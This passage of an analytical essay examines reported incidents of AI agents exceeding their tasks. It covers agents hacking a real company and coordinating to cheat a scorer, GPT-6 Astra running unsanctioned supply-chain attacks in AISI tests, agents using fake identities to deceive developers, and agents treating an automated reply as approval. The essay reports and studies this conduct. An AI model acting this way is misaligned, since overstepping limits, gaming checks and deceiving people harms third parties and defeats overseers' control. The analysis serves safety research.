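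The agents' written reasoning shows that many of them had information that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this but wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset because it considered this manipulation. But such concerns rarely changed what the agents did.

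Mistaken beliefs may better explain some of the year's other incidents. Anthropic describes four during tests of its Claude models' hacking skills. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. An agent that is wrong about its situation can do harm while pursuing the goal it was given. In a separate test by AISI, according to OpenAI, Sol took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way into the simulated network it was supposed to attack. AISI had listed out-of-scope systems but hadn't explained how the agents could use the internet. We don't need to attribute a new desire to the models to explain either case.

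### Comparing Astra with Sol

If agents become more independent as they become more capable, newer models should exceed their instructions more often. AISI's tests of September 2026 seem to confirm this. The researchers simulated situations in which a model could attack targets outside its assignment by tampering with software that other people rely on, which is called a supply-chain attack. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), AISI explains that it had switched off safeguards that would probably have blocked much of this behaviour.

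The difference between Astra and Sol can't establish a trend with capability, because the two models were also trained differently. OpenAI says its changes for Astra ranged from the mix of pre-training data to how answers were graded in reinforcement learning. Any of these changes could have affected how Astra treats the limits of a task. Comparing models within one family, as with Qwen3, would better isolate the effect of capability.

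The rates also combine a model's inclination to attack with its skill:

P(completed attack) = P(starts an attack) × P(finishes it, once started)

Suppose both models started an attack in 40% of runs, and Astra finished 73% of its attacks while Sol finished about 16%. The results would almost exactly match the reported rates, even though both models were equally inclined to attack. These numbers are invented, and skill probably isn't the whole explanation, because AISI says that Astra also carried out a range of unsanctioned attack activities more often, including using fake identities to deceive developers.

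By contrast, OpenAI found that Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol in the company's own simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. OpenAI has an interest in this result, but both its finding and AISI's could be right, since a model may behave better in ordinary work and worse in the particular situation AISI constructed. AISI also warns that a model may act differently if it notices it is in a simulation.

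Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did, so it was not simply the more independent model. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes took this as approval, even after noting that the reply was probably automated.

### Desires below superintelligence

The Hugging Face agents could work for days without supervision, found another way when something blocked them, and acted on a desire to pass. The threshold reading therefore fails for desire in this sense. The desire to pass was also far more "productive", in Jebari and Lundborg's terms, than AlphaZero's desire to win, because it directed the agents' behaviour towards a scorer, another company's computers and one another.

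Wijk and colleagues think that the 1,200 cooperating agents achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, even with much more time. A defender of the threshold reading might therefore argue that the group could be superhuman even if none of its members was. But its achievements were mostly in hacking, a much narrower range of tasks than an ASI would have to master. The group also failed to find a general way to fool the scorer during the study period. And the agents were already trying to cheat before they found the message board.

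The incident fits the stakes reading well. In 2024, OpenAI's o1 got around a fault in a hacking test in an unexpected way, and the effects stayed inside the test. The 2026 agents had a similar aim but more time, more skill and hundreds of collaborators, and they broke into a real company.

Researchers don't yet know whether any of these agents had given itself a goal. Each agent's run ended when it submitted its work, so nobody could see what it would have done after passing. Researchers could test this in a sealed environment by telling agents that they had passed, leaving them plenty of time and a way to communicate, and giving them no further task. If the agents stopped working, their goals probably ended with the exercise. If they kept helping one another, they would have a goal that continued after the task, and researchers would still need to find out whether training had produced it.
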